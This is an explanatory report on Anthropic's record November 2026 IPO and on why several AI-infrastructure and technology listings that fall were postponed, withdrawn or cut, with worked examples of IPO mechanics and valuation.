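# Anthropic as the last technology listing of fall 2026

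## What is an initial public offering, and what can stop one?

On 22 October, Wang (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*, that Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, was the only company left on the fall calendar of technology listings. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The listing mattered to the whole market because it was big enough to absorb money that other companies hoped to raise, and because its reception would show them whether investors still wanted new technology shares.

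An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. Until then, the owners are usually founders, employees and private investors, who have few ways to sell their shares. The IPO raises money for the company and gives existing owners a market where they can eventually sell. In the United States, a company must by law register any offer or sale of shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, unless it qualifies for an exemption. Much of the work of an IPO goes into that registration.

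### From confidential filing to lock-up

A company first hires investment banks, called underwriters, to manage the sale and find buyers. It drafts a registration statement with its lawyers, typically on Form S-1. Most of the S-1 consists of the prospectus, which describes the company's business, accounts and risks, its plans for the money and the terms of the offer. Many companies first send the SEC a draft that the public cannot see, a process the SEC opened to companies of every size in 2017. This confidential filing does not commit the company to going public. When Anthropic announced its own in June 2026, it called the filing an option to go public and said the sale would depend on market conditions.

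SEC staff reply with written comments, which may ask for more information, a clearer explanation or a correction. The company answers each comment by letter and amends its draft, and its answers can prompt further comments, as the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) explains. The staff's general policy is to review every IPO in full, which typically takes 90 to 150 days, according to the law firm Orrick's *IPO Insights* (2018). The staff look only at disclosure and do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. The SEC publishes the letters no sooner than 20 business days after it clears the offering, so when a company stalls at this stage, reporters usually depend on unnamed sources for the reason.

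Next the company publishes its prospectus. Under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017), a company that has used the confidential route must do this at least 15 days before its roadshow, the period in which managers and bankers market the shares to investors. It must also release its earlier drafts. The SEC kept the 15-day condition when it loosened other filing rules in March 2025, as the accounting firm KPMG noted. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, and the roadshow began on 10 November, after the minimum 15 days. Once the prospectus is public, competitors and customers can read the company's accounts whether or not the sale goes ahead.

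The roadshow opens with a proposed number of shares and a price range. During the meetings, the banks ask each client how many shares it would like and at what price, and compile the answers in an order book. These orders are only indications of interest, so a company can have a full order book at the end of the roadshow and still have sold nothing. Nobody may sell the shares, or accept an offer to buy them, until the SEC declares the registration statement effective. Anthropic (2026) repeated this warning when it launched its roadshow.

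Once the company has dealt with every comment, it asks the SEC to declare the statement effective. The banks recommend a price, the company decides, and trading normally starts the next day. According to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a guide for the public, competing interests affect that price. A high price raises more money for the company and also benefits the banks, which usually earn a percentage of the proceeds. But the banks also have to sell all the shares to clients who want a low price. A low offer price makes the sale easier and often leads to a jump on the first day, which pleases the new shareholders but may mean the company could have charged more. The first trade takes place at the price that matches buyers and sellers on the exchange, which may be far from the offer price.

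The banks usually also have an over-allotment option, which lets them buy extra shares from the company at the offer price, commonly for 30 days. The *5110. Corporate Financing Rule* of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, caps the option at 15% of the base offer in sales where the banks commit to buying all the shares and reselling them. When it set its price, Anthropic (2026) announced that its banks had the full 15%, an option on 147 million shares on top of the base offer of 980 million.

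Founders, employees and early investors agree not to sell their shares during a lock-up period, typically 180 days. Until it ends, most of the float, the stock that is free to trade, is what the company sold in the offering. A small float can push the price up steeply if demand is strong. The price may also fall sharply if many of the locked-up shares reach the market on the day the lock-up expires.

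### Who buys the shares

Banks place most IPO shares with institutions and wealthy clients. They most want long-only investors, which are funds that buy shares to hold them and do not bet on falling prices. Many mutual and pension funds are of this kind. Wang describes them as the stable base of a newly listed company's shareholders. A fund that plans to hold for years keeps its shares when the price fluctuates, and it may buy more if it received fewer than it wanted. A large fund's order also somewhat reassures smaller investors, because the fund's analysts have usually estimated the company's value. Companies were cautious in October 2026 partly because few long-only funds took part in the listing of Oura, a maker of smart rings.

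Hedge funds can bet on falling prices as well as rising ones, and many buy and sell within days. Banks want some hedge funds in the book because a market needs sellers. A book made up mostly of hedge funds is risky, though, because they may sell much of their stock on the first morning. US securities law does not forbid such quick resale, known as flipping, but banks discourage it by giving no shares to clients who have done it before. The size of the book is a poor guide to demand, because investors who expect the banks to cut back their orders ask for more than they want.

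Retail investors, individuals who invest their own money, mostly buy on the exchange after trading begins. Some companies reserve shares for them at the offer price. Anthropic reserved up to 20% of its offer this way, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

Index funds hold the shares in a published index, in the proportions set by its rules. They generally buy a new company's shares only when the index provider adds it, and then they have to pay the market price, whatever their managers think of it. Neither Anthropic nor the rocket company SpaceX, which had listed in June, was in the S&P 500 index of large US companies on the day of Anthropic's debut, so buying by funds that track that index could not yet support either share price.

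### An example in numbers

Suppose a company offers 100 million new shares at $20 each and will have 1 billion shares in all after the sale. It raises $2 billion before the banks' fee. Its market value, the share price multiplied by the number of shares, is $20 billion. Only the new shares can trade at first, so the float is 10%. If the banks use a 15% over-allotment option in full, the company issues another 15 million shares. It then raises $2.3 billion before the fee, its market value is $20.3 billion, and the float is about 11.3%.

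| | Base offer | With the full option |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold | 100 million | 115 million |
| Money raised | $2.0 billion | $2.3 billion |
| All shares | 1,000 million | 1,015 million |
| Float | 10% | 11.3% |
| Market value at $20 | $20.0 billion | $20.3 billion |

The option also helps the banks support the share price. Banks commonly sell all 115 million shares at the start, when the company has supplied only 100 million, so they owe their clients 15 million. If the price drops to $18, they buy those 15 million on the exchange, which slows the fall and earns them $30 million because they sold the shares at $20. The company then issues no extra shares and keeps its $2.0 billion. If the price climbs to $25, buying on the exchange would cost the banks $75 million more than they received, so they use the option to buy the shares from the company at $20. Full use of an option therefore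 usually indicates that the shares have traded above the offer price.

At $25 a share, the company's market value is $25 billion on the base count, but it has raised no more per share than before. The buyers of the first 100 million shares have gained $500 million, some of which the company might have raised by setting a higher offer price. Another 900 million shares are still under lock-up. If their owners sell a tenth of them when it expires, they will add 90 million shares to the roughly 100 million already trading.

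The company receives money only for the shares it sells itself. If existing owners had sold 20 million of the 100 million shares, the company would have received $1.6 billion and those owners $400 million, and the float would have been the same.

### Where an offering can stop

Comments from SEC staff can stop an offering from going ahead on schedule. The staff will not declare a registration statement effective if they have reason to believe that it is incomplete or inaccurate on an important point, so a company still answering questions when its planned week arrives has to postpone. The AI infrastructure provider Nscale, one of the companies whose offerings slipped in the fall of 2026, was delayed partly by staff comments, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters.

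Weak demand shows up later, during the roadshow or in private talks with investors before it. If the example company finds buyers for only 60 million shares at $20, its banks will not commit to buying 100 million. The company may then cancel the offering and look for another form of financing, according to the *IPO Glossary* from Fidelity, a broker.

A falling market can lower the price investors will pay for a company's shares even if its business has not changed. Investors value a newcomer largely by comparing it with similar companies that are already public. If those companies' shares fall 30% between the first filing and the roadshow, investors who would have paid $20 a share may offer $14.

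The owners must then decide whether to accept $14. If private investors paid $18 a share a year earlier, the sale would publicly establish a loss on their shares, and employees' stock options might become worthless. The owners can refuse if the company has cash or can raise it privately, but refusing is harder if it needs the money soon. Most offerings would sell at some price, so "there was no demand" and "the price was too low" often describe the same failure. In September, one investor said in ION Analytics' *Anthropic leads pack of IPO issuers racing to price listings* (2026) that if the supply of new shares unsettled the market, valuations would have to come down for some of the deals to succeed.

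A company may then postpone, withdraw or cut its offering, and news reports often blur the three. A company that postpones moves the sale to a later date and keeps its registration alive. This takes no formal step, because the cover of an S-1, including Anthropic's, normally carries a clause that delays the registration from taking effect until the SEC acts. Without the clause, it would take effect automatically after 20 days. A company that withdraws asks the SEC to cancel a public registration, and must file again if it changes its mind. A company that cuts its offering sells fewer shares or accepts a lower price. In the example, selling 100 million shares at $14 would raise $1.4 billion and value the company at $14 billion. Selling 60 million at $20 would raise $1.2 billion and keep the higher valuation, but leave fewer shares available for public trading.

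In October, Reuters wrote that two companies had "pulled or paused" their offerings, which leaves open whether they had withdrawn or postponed them. A company that has only filed confidentially can also give up without public notice, so a count of abandoned listings is probably too low.

### Why the calendar narrows in the fall

New listings depend on fund managers being at work. The market for them traditionally reopens after Labor Day, the first Monday in September, and slows for Thanksgiving in late November and again before Christmas. Trading is thin in those weeks, which makes a new share's price more volatile, and a manager who has had a good year has little reason to risk those gains in December on a company with no trading history.

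National elections also shorten the listing calendar. The US midterms of 2026 fell on 3 November, and ION Analytics counted 42 working days between the post-summer reopening and the vote. Several market participants expected companies to try to price their offerings before then, fearing legal battles over the results or impulsive moves by President Trump if his party did badly. Opinion was divided about the weeks after the vote. One investor thought the uncertainty would probably lead to a quiet end to the year, but that a calm result might allow some US companies to list late in the year. Another knew of several good companies that were waiting until late November, December or early 2027.

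The 15-day rule shortened the late window. A company that waited for the result and published its prospectus on 4 November could not begin its roadshow until the 19th, with five trading days left before Thanksgiving. Orrick's *Making IPOs Great Again* (2026) reports that members of an SEC advisory committee had suggested shortening or abolishing the wait so that smaller companies could use a good market while it lasted.

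SEC rules also limit the age of the figures in a prospectus. A company relying on its June accounts generally has to add September-quarter figures from about mid-November. By mid-February, a first-time issuer needs audited full-year results, which can take until March to prepare. A delay of a few weeks in October may therefore postpone an offering by several months.

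## Which technology listings were delayed, withdrawn or cut in the fall of 2026?

The claim that Anthropic was the last technology listing of the fall comes from Wang's Reuters analysis of 22 October, which names six AI computing companies that had postponed or dropped their listings: Switch, Nscale, SB Energy, AirTrunk REIT, Firmus and Elice. A day earlier in Fortune, *Is Anthropic the IPO market's last hope for 2026?* (Chittum, 2026) described the same slump with mostly smaller companies: the Chinese manufacturer Kepuni, the space company Gravitics, Elice and Oura. Wang also mentions Oura, and the two articles contradict each other on both Elice and Oura.

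They also rest on different evidence. Anyone can check Chittum's four cases. Kepuni filed its withdrawal with the SEC, the research firm Renaissance Capital reported the cut at Gravitics, Elice's share price is public, and Oura announced its own decision. Unnamed people were the source for most of what was new in Wang's article, including the delays at Switch and Nscale, the SEC comments on Nscale's filing and the shortage of long-only investors in Oura's offering. For SB Energy, AirTrunk and Firmus, Wang relied on earlier Reuters reports. Nscale declined to comment and Switch did not respond.

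Wang's sources on Anthropic's timetable were right about both the prospectus and the roadshow, but they may not be the same people who talked about Nscale or Oura.

| Company | Business | Exchange | Planned size | Position by 26 October | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Data center operator | US, not public | Not public | Postponed to later in 2026 | Market conditions |
| Nscale | British AI cloud provider | New York Stock Exchange | $3 billion | Postponed to later in 2026 | SEC comments, low valuation |
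| SB Energy | Data center developer | US | $5–7 billion | Postponed, perhaps to December or 2027 | Doubts about valuation, SEC review |
| AirTrunk REIT | Data center property trust | Singapore | $1.5 billion | Postponed to 2027 | Weak demand |
| Firmus | Australian AI cloud provider | Not given by Reuters | Not given by Reuters | Price cut by 25%, then withdrawn | Low valuation |
| Oura | Smart rings | Nasdaq | Up to $2.2 billion | Postponed on 29 September | "Uncertainty in the IPO market" |
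| Elice | AI cloud and software | Kosdaq, South Korea | 201.1 billion won ($150 million) | Listed on 20 October | None: the sale went ahead |
| Gravitics | Space systems | US | $50 million | Cut by 60% on 20 October | None given by Fortune |
| Kepuni | Manufacturing | Nasdaq | $15 million | Withdrawn on 19 October | None given by Fortune |

### The AI infrastructure companies

SB Energy was the first of the AI infrastructure companies to delay its listing. The company, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, plans a data center in Ohio that could become the world's largest, and wants to lease all of it to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. *软银旗下SB Energy加速IPO进程*, published by the Chinese financial site JRJ (金融界, 2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report that SB Energy hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion in September. OpenAI was also an investor in SB Energy, and the draft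 prospectus listed a decline in OpenAI's finances as a major risk.

SB Energy published its prospectus on 2 September and amended it on the 21st, according to JRJ's *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者* (2026). The 15-day wait before the roadshow was over by the 17th, but the roadshow did not start. Citing The New York Times, Bu (卜) reports in *全球最大数据中心融资遇阻* that investors doubted a valuation of $50 billion or more, and that the banks could not find enough buyers in the price range the company and its advisers had set. SB Energy expected $439 billion in revenue from its Ohio site over about 20 years from 2028, but it had no data center in operation. It arranged a call for OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, to speak to investors about the project, which some of them took as a sign that the company knew of their doubts.

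SB Energy's IPO moved to mid or late October. On 22 October, The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported, again citing unnamed people, that the company might wait until December or the following year.

Nscale, which rents out computing power for AI, filed publicly on 18 September for a listing in New York. Dina (2026), in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO*, gives the planned size as $3 billion. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets co-ordinates for IPO in New York* mentions a target valuation of $35 billion, while Zhang (张), in *AI数据中心泡沫将近？*, cites a Bloomberg figure of about $30 billion. According to the same Bloomberg report, some investors thought $16 billion to $19 billion was more likely to attract buyers, which is 37% to 47% below $30 billion.

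The figures in Nscale's prospectus help explain the gap. Zhang reports that the company had signed contracts worth $103.4 billion, but only $2.6 billion of these were in operation. It had promised about 1,346 megawatts of capacity and had 55 running. Microsoft and Anthropic accounted for about 85% of the order backlog, and Anthropic could leave its contract without further obligation. Nscale lost $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026.

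In mid-October the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had pulled out of an Nscale site at Loughton in Essex. Officials from the grid operator had told Nscale that the site might not get power until the 2030s. Nscale said the problem was with the grid around London and that its relationship with Microsoft was still strong.

Nscale could have started its roadshow on 3 October under the 15-day rule, but on 19 October it had not, and was still answering the SEC. Wang's sources expected a listing later in 2026 but stressed that the plan could change. By 11 November, the Chinese outlet Jiemian (界面) was reporting in *英国AI云服务商Nscale据报考虑推迟350亿美元IPO* (2026) that the listing might move to 2027. Nscale's funding gave it some room to wait. ServerNews' *ИИ-компании испугались биржи* (2026), a Russian account of Wang's article, links to a report that the company had raised $3.36 billion ahead of the planned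 IPO, with Nvidia among the largest investors.

Less is public about Switch because it had filed only confidentially. Wang's sources said the company had also moved its plans to later in the year, but gave no reason specific to it.

Reuters described the offerings of two companies, AirTrunk and Firmus, as "pulled or paused", and other reports specify which was which. AirTrunk, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, wanted to raise $1.5 billion in Singapore through a real estate investment trust (REIT), which owns property and passes most of the rent on to its shareholders. It increased the yield on offer to about 6%, in effect lowering the price for the same income, but still had to postpone the sale to 2027, according to Zhang. Firmus, backed by Nvidia, lowered its price by a quarter and then withdrew in early October. Zhang also reports that Vitro, a data center subsidiary of the Philippine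 telecom company PLDT, moved a REIT listing to 2027, which Wang does not mention.

### Oura never went public

On 29 September, hours before Oura was due to set its IPO price, chief executive Tom Hale announced that the company was postponing the sale, according to Chittum's *Why Oura really pulled its IPO* (2026). AP's *Smart ring maker Oura puts off initial public offering* (2026) confirms the postponement, citing the company's press release. Wang's phrase "Oura's recent IPO" wrongly suggests that the company had gone public, but Wang's point about long-only investors still makes sense if it describes the orders that the banks had collected before the postponement.

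Sources told Fortune and Axios that investors had asked for about five times the shares Oura was offering. But Primack (2026), in *Smart-ring maker Oura delays $2 billion IPO*, notes that they were still unwilling to pay the top of the $40 to $44 price range.

Oura blamed uncertainty in the IPO market. Primack's source partly agreed, pointing to volatile bond yields and oil prices. Several specialists who spoke to Fortune were unconvinced. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, called the market remarkably stable, and in early October the S&P 500 was less than 1% below its record. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, said that companies always blame market conditions and never admit that they had unrealistic ideas of their worth.

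Oura's price was ambitious. The middle of the range would have valued the company at $13.5 billion, and Bloomberg reported that some investors stayed away because of the valuation. Oura gets most of its revenue from selling rings, and Kat Siu of IPOX, which builds indexes of newly listed companies, thought such a price defensible for a digital health platform but high for a ring manufacturer.

The structure of the sale made a compromise harder. Existing shareholders were to sell nearly three-quarters of the 50 million shares, so at $42 a share they would have received about $1.5 billion and the company less than $600 million. Those shareholders could keep their stock if they thought it was worth more. Some had probably had a chance to sell in February, when the company completed a $534 million tender offer, a purchase of shares from existing holders.

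### Elice did go public

Wang also mistakenly writes that Elice, a "South Korean AI chip startup", had just shelved its listing. Two days earlier, Reuters' *S. Korean firm's debut plunge adds to investor concerns about AI spending* (2026) had reported that Elice's shares fell 32% on their first day of trading. No South Korean IPO of more than $100 million had ever had a worse first day, according to Dealogic. The report describes Elice as a provider of AI cloud services and software, rather than a chip company, and says it planned to spend most of the proceeds on portable data centers. ServerNews' summary of Wang's article, published a day after it, doesn't mention Elice, so Reuters may have corrected the article in a later version.

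The two Reuters articles cannot both be right, and the prices support the earlier one, though its closing price appears to be slightly wrong. It reports a close of 60,500 won against an offer price of 90,500, which would be a fall of 33%. EconoTimes' *Elice Shares Close 32% Below Offer Price in Kosdaq Debut* (2026) gives 61,500, which matches both the reported percentage and the next day's gain.

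Bad timing explains much of the drop in Elice's share price. Elice set its price on 6 October at the top of its range, after institutions had ordered almost 389 times the shares available. Shares in AI infrastructure companies then dropped sharply, and the price was out of date by the time trading began two weeks later. Institutions were net sellers of 35.4 billion won of Elice stock on the first day. In New York, trading usually begins one day after pricing, which leaves much less time for the market to move.

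*Little-known Korean AI firm grabs spotlight as Wall Street's AI litmus test* (Lee, 2026) reports that the shares then recovered, rising 29.92% on 21 October and 17.15% on 22 October to close 3.4% above the offer price. Investors who had bought in the IPO and kept their shares had a small profit on the day Wang's article appeared.

Chittum's remaining examples are far smaller. Gravitics cut its offering by 60% but had not abandoned it, and it is unclear from Fortune's wording whether $50 million was the size before or after the cut. Kepuni, which had planned to raise $15 million, is the clearest case of a formal withdrawal.

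### Market causes and other causes

Price was the obstacle in most of the larger cases. "It's a question of price," Ritter told Fortune, adding that the companies did not necessarily have bad business models. Interest rates had risen, and the shares and bonds of CoreWeave, an AI infrastructure company, had fallen steeply, so investors offered less for similar businesses. AirTrunk and Firmus fit this explanation best, because both offered investors better terms and still could not complete their sales.

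The SEC's review also mattered for Nscale and SB Energy, though outsiders can't tell how much. The New York Times attributed SB Energy's delay to doubts about its valuation. In the same week, Bloomberg reported that the roadshow would begin once the SEC had finished its review, according to Hwang (황, 2026) in *SB에너지, IPO 착수*. The two reports can both be true, since a company has little reason to answer the SEC quickly if investors are offering half of what it wants.

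Other problems were specific to the companies. Nscale's flagship site in Norway was six months late after cooling leaks, construction delays and a fire, and only 6.4 of its planned 30 megawatts were running. SB Energy depended on one customer for its main project. These weaknesses would have counted against the companies in any market, but investors had become less willing to overlook them. Goldman Sachs credit analysts, quoted by Zhang, wrote that capital was still available but investors had become more selective, and that the market increasingly separated companies that could pay for their own growth from those that relied on outside financing.

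Anthropic's own plans to list were probably another reason the calendar was empty of other listings. Two of Wang's sources said that other companies did not want to compete with Anthropic for institutional investors' attention and money.

Companies' public explanations don't help much in weighing these causes, because companies have a strong incentive to list causes outside their control. Holtec, a nuclear energy company that postponed its IPO in September, cited energy costs, trade tensions, military conflicts and fears of inflation, according to Fortune. Bu reports that Holtec's main reason was uncertainty about data center construction.

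### Was Anthropic really the only one left?

At least six of the nine companies planned to list in the United States: Switch, Nscale, SB Energy, Oura, Gravitics and Kepuni. AirTrunk had chosen Singapore, Elice had chosen South Korea, and neither Reuters article gives an exchange for Firmus. So only three of Wang's six examples are clearly missing from the US listing calendar, and one of the others, Elice, went ahead with its sale.

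The evidence also includes only two clear examples of technology companies outside AI infrastructure, Oura and Gravitics, and Oura postponed its listing before the worst of the October fall in AI shares. Neither article names a US software or internet company that had changed its plans. Wang's examples support a narrower claim, that investors had largely stopped buying new shares in companies that build and rent out data centers. Those companies were still a large part of the market. People familiar with the matter had told The New York Times that such companies would account for about a third of new share issues in the rest of 2026.

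Besides Anthropic, several other technology companies still had plans to list that fall. Wang's sources expected Switch and Nscale to list before the end of the year, and SB Energy was considering December. Gravitics was about to sell its reduced offering when Chittum wrote. ServerNews also links to reports that the chip maker Altera wanted to raise $2 billion in an IPO that year and that the data center company DayOne was preparing one. Wang mentions neither. Anthropic had not announced a date by 22 October, but it was the only company for which either article gave a particular week.

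Oura, Nscale, SB Energy and AirTrunk, whose listings did not go ahead as planned, had together hoped to raise between $11.7 billion and $13.7 billion, less than a fifth of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June.

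## Why did investors turn wary of new technology shares?

Four months after SpaceX's record listing, investors would not pay what much smaller companies were asking. The slowdown started before the worst of the fall in AI shares. Grice (2026), in *Since SpaceX's debut, hopes of a blockbuster IPO season have ground to a halt*, wrote on 5 October that momentum had already crashed. Nasdaq had 46 IPOs in the third quarter, down from 76 a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq IPOs Fall to 46 as Issuers Reconsider Listing Timing* (2026).

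Market conditions had been unusually good in the spring. One investor told ION Analytics that rising share prices and low volatility had helped companies complete offerings in the second quarter. He expected more volatility in the fall, because September and October are often weak months for shares and many investors were still hedging their AI holdings ahead of the midterms.

### Higher interest rates

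The yield on the 10-year US Treasury note, the usual benchmark for long-term interest rates, rose from about 4.5% when SpaceX listed to 5% in late October (Hughes, 2026, *Anthropic's $100 billion bet is the only market that matters now*). It had reached 5.31% on 5 October, according to Treasury data reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Treasury Yield Fell 22 Basis Points to 5.09%* (2026). Bond investors worried about inflation, which reached 3.7% in September, and about the rate increases the Federal Reserve might need to control it.

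Higher yields reduce what a share is worth today. If a company's payments to its owners grow at a constant rate forever, the value of the company is

V = C / (r − g)

where C is the cash it will pay out next year, r is the annual return investors require and g is the annual growth rate. The required return consists of the yield on safe government bonds plus an extra return for risk. If the bond yield rises by half a percentage point and the extra return stays the same, r also rises by half a point. With C = 1 and g = 5%, raising r from 9% to 9.5% cuts V from 25 to 22.2, or about 11%. These numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real company.

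| Illustration (C = 1) | r | g | V | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9% | 5% | 25 | |
| Yield up half a point | 9.5% | 5% | 22.2 | −11% |
| Yield up 0.8 points, as at the October peak | 9.8% | 5% | 20.8 | −17% |
| Growth down half a point, yield unchanged | 9% | 4.5% | 22.2 | −11% |
| Faster-growing company, starting point | 9% | 7% | 50 | |
| Faster-growing company, yield up half a point | 9.5% | 7% | 40 | −20% |

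The faster-growing company loses more because more of its value depends on earnings expected many years from now. Most of the AI infrastructure companies that hoped to list were like this. SB Energy, for example, expected no revenue from its Ohio site before 2028.

Interest rates help explain why valuations from earlier in the year looked too high by September, but not why the market for AI listings kept getting worse. The 10-year yield fell from 5.29% on 30 September to 4.94% on 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Fell as the Fed Held Rates Steady in October* (2026), yet in October Firmus withdrew and SB Energy and Nscale slipped further. The effect of higher rates is also easy to overstate. Inflation can raise g as well as r, since companies can charge more for what they sell, and if both rise equally V does not change. The S&P 500 was close to its record in early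 October, when yields were near their peak, so higher rates had not pulled down large companies' shares in general.

### CoreWeave and the doubts about AI spending

Higher rates are most dangerous for a company that has to keep borrowing. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, went from three data centers to 51 in four years and paid for much of this with debt, according to *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns* (Deutscher, 2026). It planned capital spending of $35 billion to $39 billion in 2026, almost three times its expected revenue, and analysts expected it to lose $2.13 billion. BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026), a Reuters report, puts its debt at around $50 billion, while the company had reported $35.6 billion at the end of June. New borrowing or a wider definition of debt may explain the difference.

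On 13 October the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart on X showing that the yield on one batch of CoreWeave's bonds had passed 15%. Elon Musk replied "Yikes". The next morning US inflation came in higher than expected, and CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5% that day, their worst drop since February. Analysts at BCA Research, quoted in KSL's *CoreWeave shares, bonds headed for steep weekly losses as AI borrowing concerns mount*, blamed the inflation figure, because CoreWeave was a heavily indebted bet on future demand for data centers. But *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) called the immediate cause hard to pinpoint.

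CoreWeave's bond prices suggest that lenders were worried about more than interest rates. Bonds the company issued in June at a yield of 9.675% yielded about 15% by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The yield rose by about 5.3 percentage points, while the 10-year Treasury yield rose by about 0.6 points. The comparison is rough because the bonds mature at different times, but it implies that only about a tenth of the increase came from higher government yields and the rest compensated lenders for the risk of lending to CoreWeave.

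The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default also climbed, to around 1,000 basis points, or $1 million a year for every $10 million of debt. Reuters calculated that this implied a nearly 63% chance of default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier. Such estimates depend on an assumption about how much lenders would recover in a default, and tend to overstate the chance of one because sellers of the insurance charge extra for taking on the risk.

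Critics of companies like CoreWeave argue that demand for AI computing may cool and that the companies will have to spend heavily again as newer chips reduce the value of the ones they own. John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at the data firm PitchBook, told Phillips and Peck that investors disliked speculative borrowing that companies would have to refinance "at punishingly high rates".

CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, wrote to staff that the market was acting irrationally and that the company's order backlog more than covered its debts. The backlog stood at $104 billion in June, about twice the higher estimate of the debt. But the backlog is expected revenue, and CoreWeave has to pay for power, staff and equipment before it can repay its lenders. Much of it also depends on three customers: Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

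The sell-off spread to companies with far stronger finances. On 14 October Oracle, which has also borrowed heavily for data centers, closed 8.8% lower, and the computer maker Dell, which supplies several AI cloud companies, lost about 11.3%. CoreWeave's shares rose 5.9% the next day but then fell again. By 23 October they were down more than 35% for the month, according to JRJ's (金融界) *空头围猎新云股！Nebius(NBIS.US)等五家公司被卖空约170亿美元，空头本月浮盈60亿* (2026).

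The same article cites figures from the data firm ORTEX on short sellers, who borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less. They had sold about $17 billion of stock in five AI infrastructure companies: CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN, Applied Digital and Core Scientific. Their paper gains for the month were about $6 billion. Short positions in CoreWeave grew from 19.6% of the float at the start of October to 23.7% as the price dropped. Some short sellers may have been protecting other investments, such as CoreWeave's bonds, rather than expecting the shares to fall.

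Short sellers of Nebius had made $2.94 billion in October but were still down $3.33 billion since January. The October fall had wiped out only part of an earlier rise, but a company that had chosen its valuation near the top of that rise was in a bad position to sell shares.

### How listed rivals set the price of a newcomer

Investors often value a newcomer using a ratio taken from listed rivals, such as the value of the business to its revenue. When that ratio falls, debt magnifies the effect on the newcomer's shares. Suppose a listed AI cloud company has annual revenue of $2 billion and investors value the whole business, debt included, at $10 billion, or five times revenue. A newcomer with revenue of $1 billion would then be worth $5 billion. If it owes lenders $2 billion, its shares are worth $3 billion. If the listed company's ratio drops to four, the newcomer's business is worth $4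 billion and its shares $2 billion. A 20% fall in the value of the business causes a 33% fall in the value of the shares, because the debt is unchanged.

Investors can also buy a listed rival instead. In late October, a fund that wanted to own an AI cloud company could buy CoreWeave for about a third less than at the start of the month. CoreWeave had published accounts, and the fund could sell its shares at any time. Nscale would have had to offer a considerable discount to compete.

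The failed listings probably added to the doubts in turn. Phillips and Peck took the series of delays, including Firmus's, as a sign that investors were uncomfortable with some AI valuations.

### Small gains for earlier buyers

Investors normally expect a discount for the risks of buying new shares, but in 2026 that discount had not paid off. By late October, the year's US IPOs were up only 2% on average, according to Bloomberg data cited by Hughes. The data center operators among them had done badly, while SpaceX had narrowly beaten the stock market. By comparison, a Treasury note paid about 5% a year with hardly any risk of default.

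Matt Kennedy, a strategist at Renaissance Capital, told Chittum that investors who make money on IPOs put it back into later ones. A fund manager whose last few IPOs had returned little would plausibly skip the next one or demand a lower price. The average gain of 2% is a crude measure, though, because it combines companies that had traded for months with others that had traded for days, and it can hide large gains and losses. It is also still a gain, so it explains a demand for bigger discounts better than a refusal to buy.

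### Did the owners ask too much?

Ritter, the IPO researcher, attributed the trouble to price. He told Chittum that some owners preferred canceling their offerings to accepting a lower valuation than they had expected.

His explanation is compatible with the others. Interest rates, CoreWeave's fall and poor returns all lowered what investors would pay, but a lower price prevents a sale only if the owners refuse it. Owners tend to adjust more slowly than buyers because they remember what private investors paid in the last funding round, while buyers check share prices every day.

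South Korea offers some support for Ritter. Seong (성, 2026) reports in *'최다 IPO 10월' 하락장 복병⋯'새내기주' 상승 탄력 꺾였다* that eight companies joined the Kosdaq exchange in October, the most in any month of 2026, even though the Kosdaq index fell 15.4%. Their shares gained 52% on average on the first day, down from 139% for September's listings. One company's 244% gain raised the October average, but the other seven still averaged about 25%. Most of the companies had evidently set prices low enough to leave buyers a profit in a falling market. Elice, which priced at the top of its range, was one of two that closed below their offer price on the first day.

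AirTrunk and Firmus are harder to explain this way, since both improved their terms and still found too few buyers. Ritter could reply that they should have gone lower, but almost any failed sale would have succeeded at some price. The explanation is therefore informative only if both sides might reasonably have accepted the same price. Nscale may have had such a price, between its own target and the much lower figures some investors suggested.

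### The option to wait

Refusing a low price can be reasonable, because an owner who does not sell today can still sell later. This option is worth the most when prices are volatile.

Suppose the owners of a private company value their shares at $15 each if they keep them, and investors would pay $16 now. Selling now gains the owners $1 a share. In six months, investors will pay either $21 or $11, with equal probability. At $21 the owners sell and gain $6, and at $11 they keep their shares and gain nothing. Waiting is worth $3 on average, even though the expected price is still $16. In a calmer market, where the price in six months will be either $17 or $15, the average gain from waiting is also $1, so the owners have no reason to delay.

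Waiting also costs something if the company needs the money. In the volatile market, the owners should sell at once if six months without the proceeds would cost them more than $2 a share. Nscale had recently raised private funding, so it could wait longer than a company that was running out of cash.

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi built a theory of IPO timing on this option in *Rational IPO Waves* (2005). In their model, private owners wait to go public until market conditions are good enough, so many companies list at around the same time and few list in between. A wave starts when investors accept lower returns, expect higher profits across the economy, or become more uncertain about how profitable new companies will be. Greater uncertainty encourages listings in the model because it makes a young company's shares more valuable, as the company's possible gains are larger than its possible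 losses. This uncertainty about profits differs from the swings in market prices that make waiting attractive in the example above.

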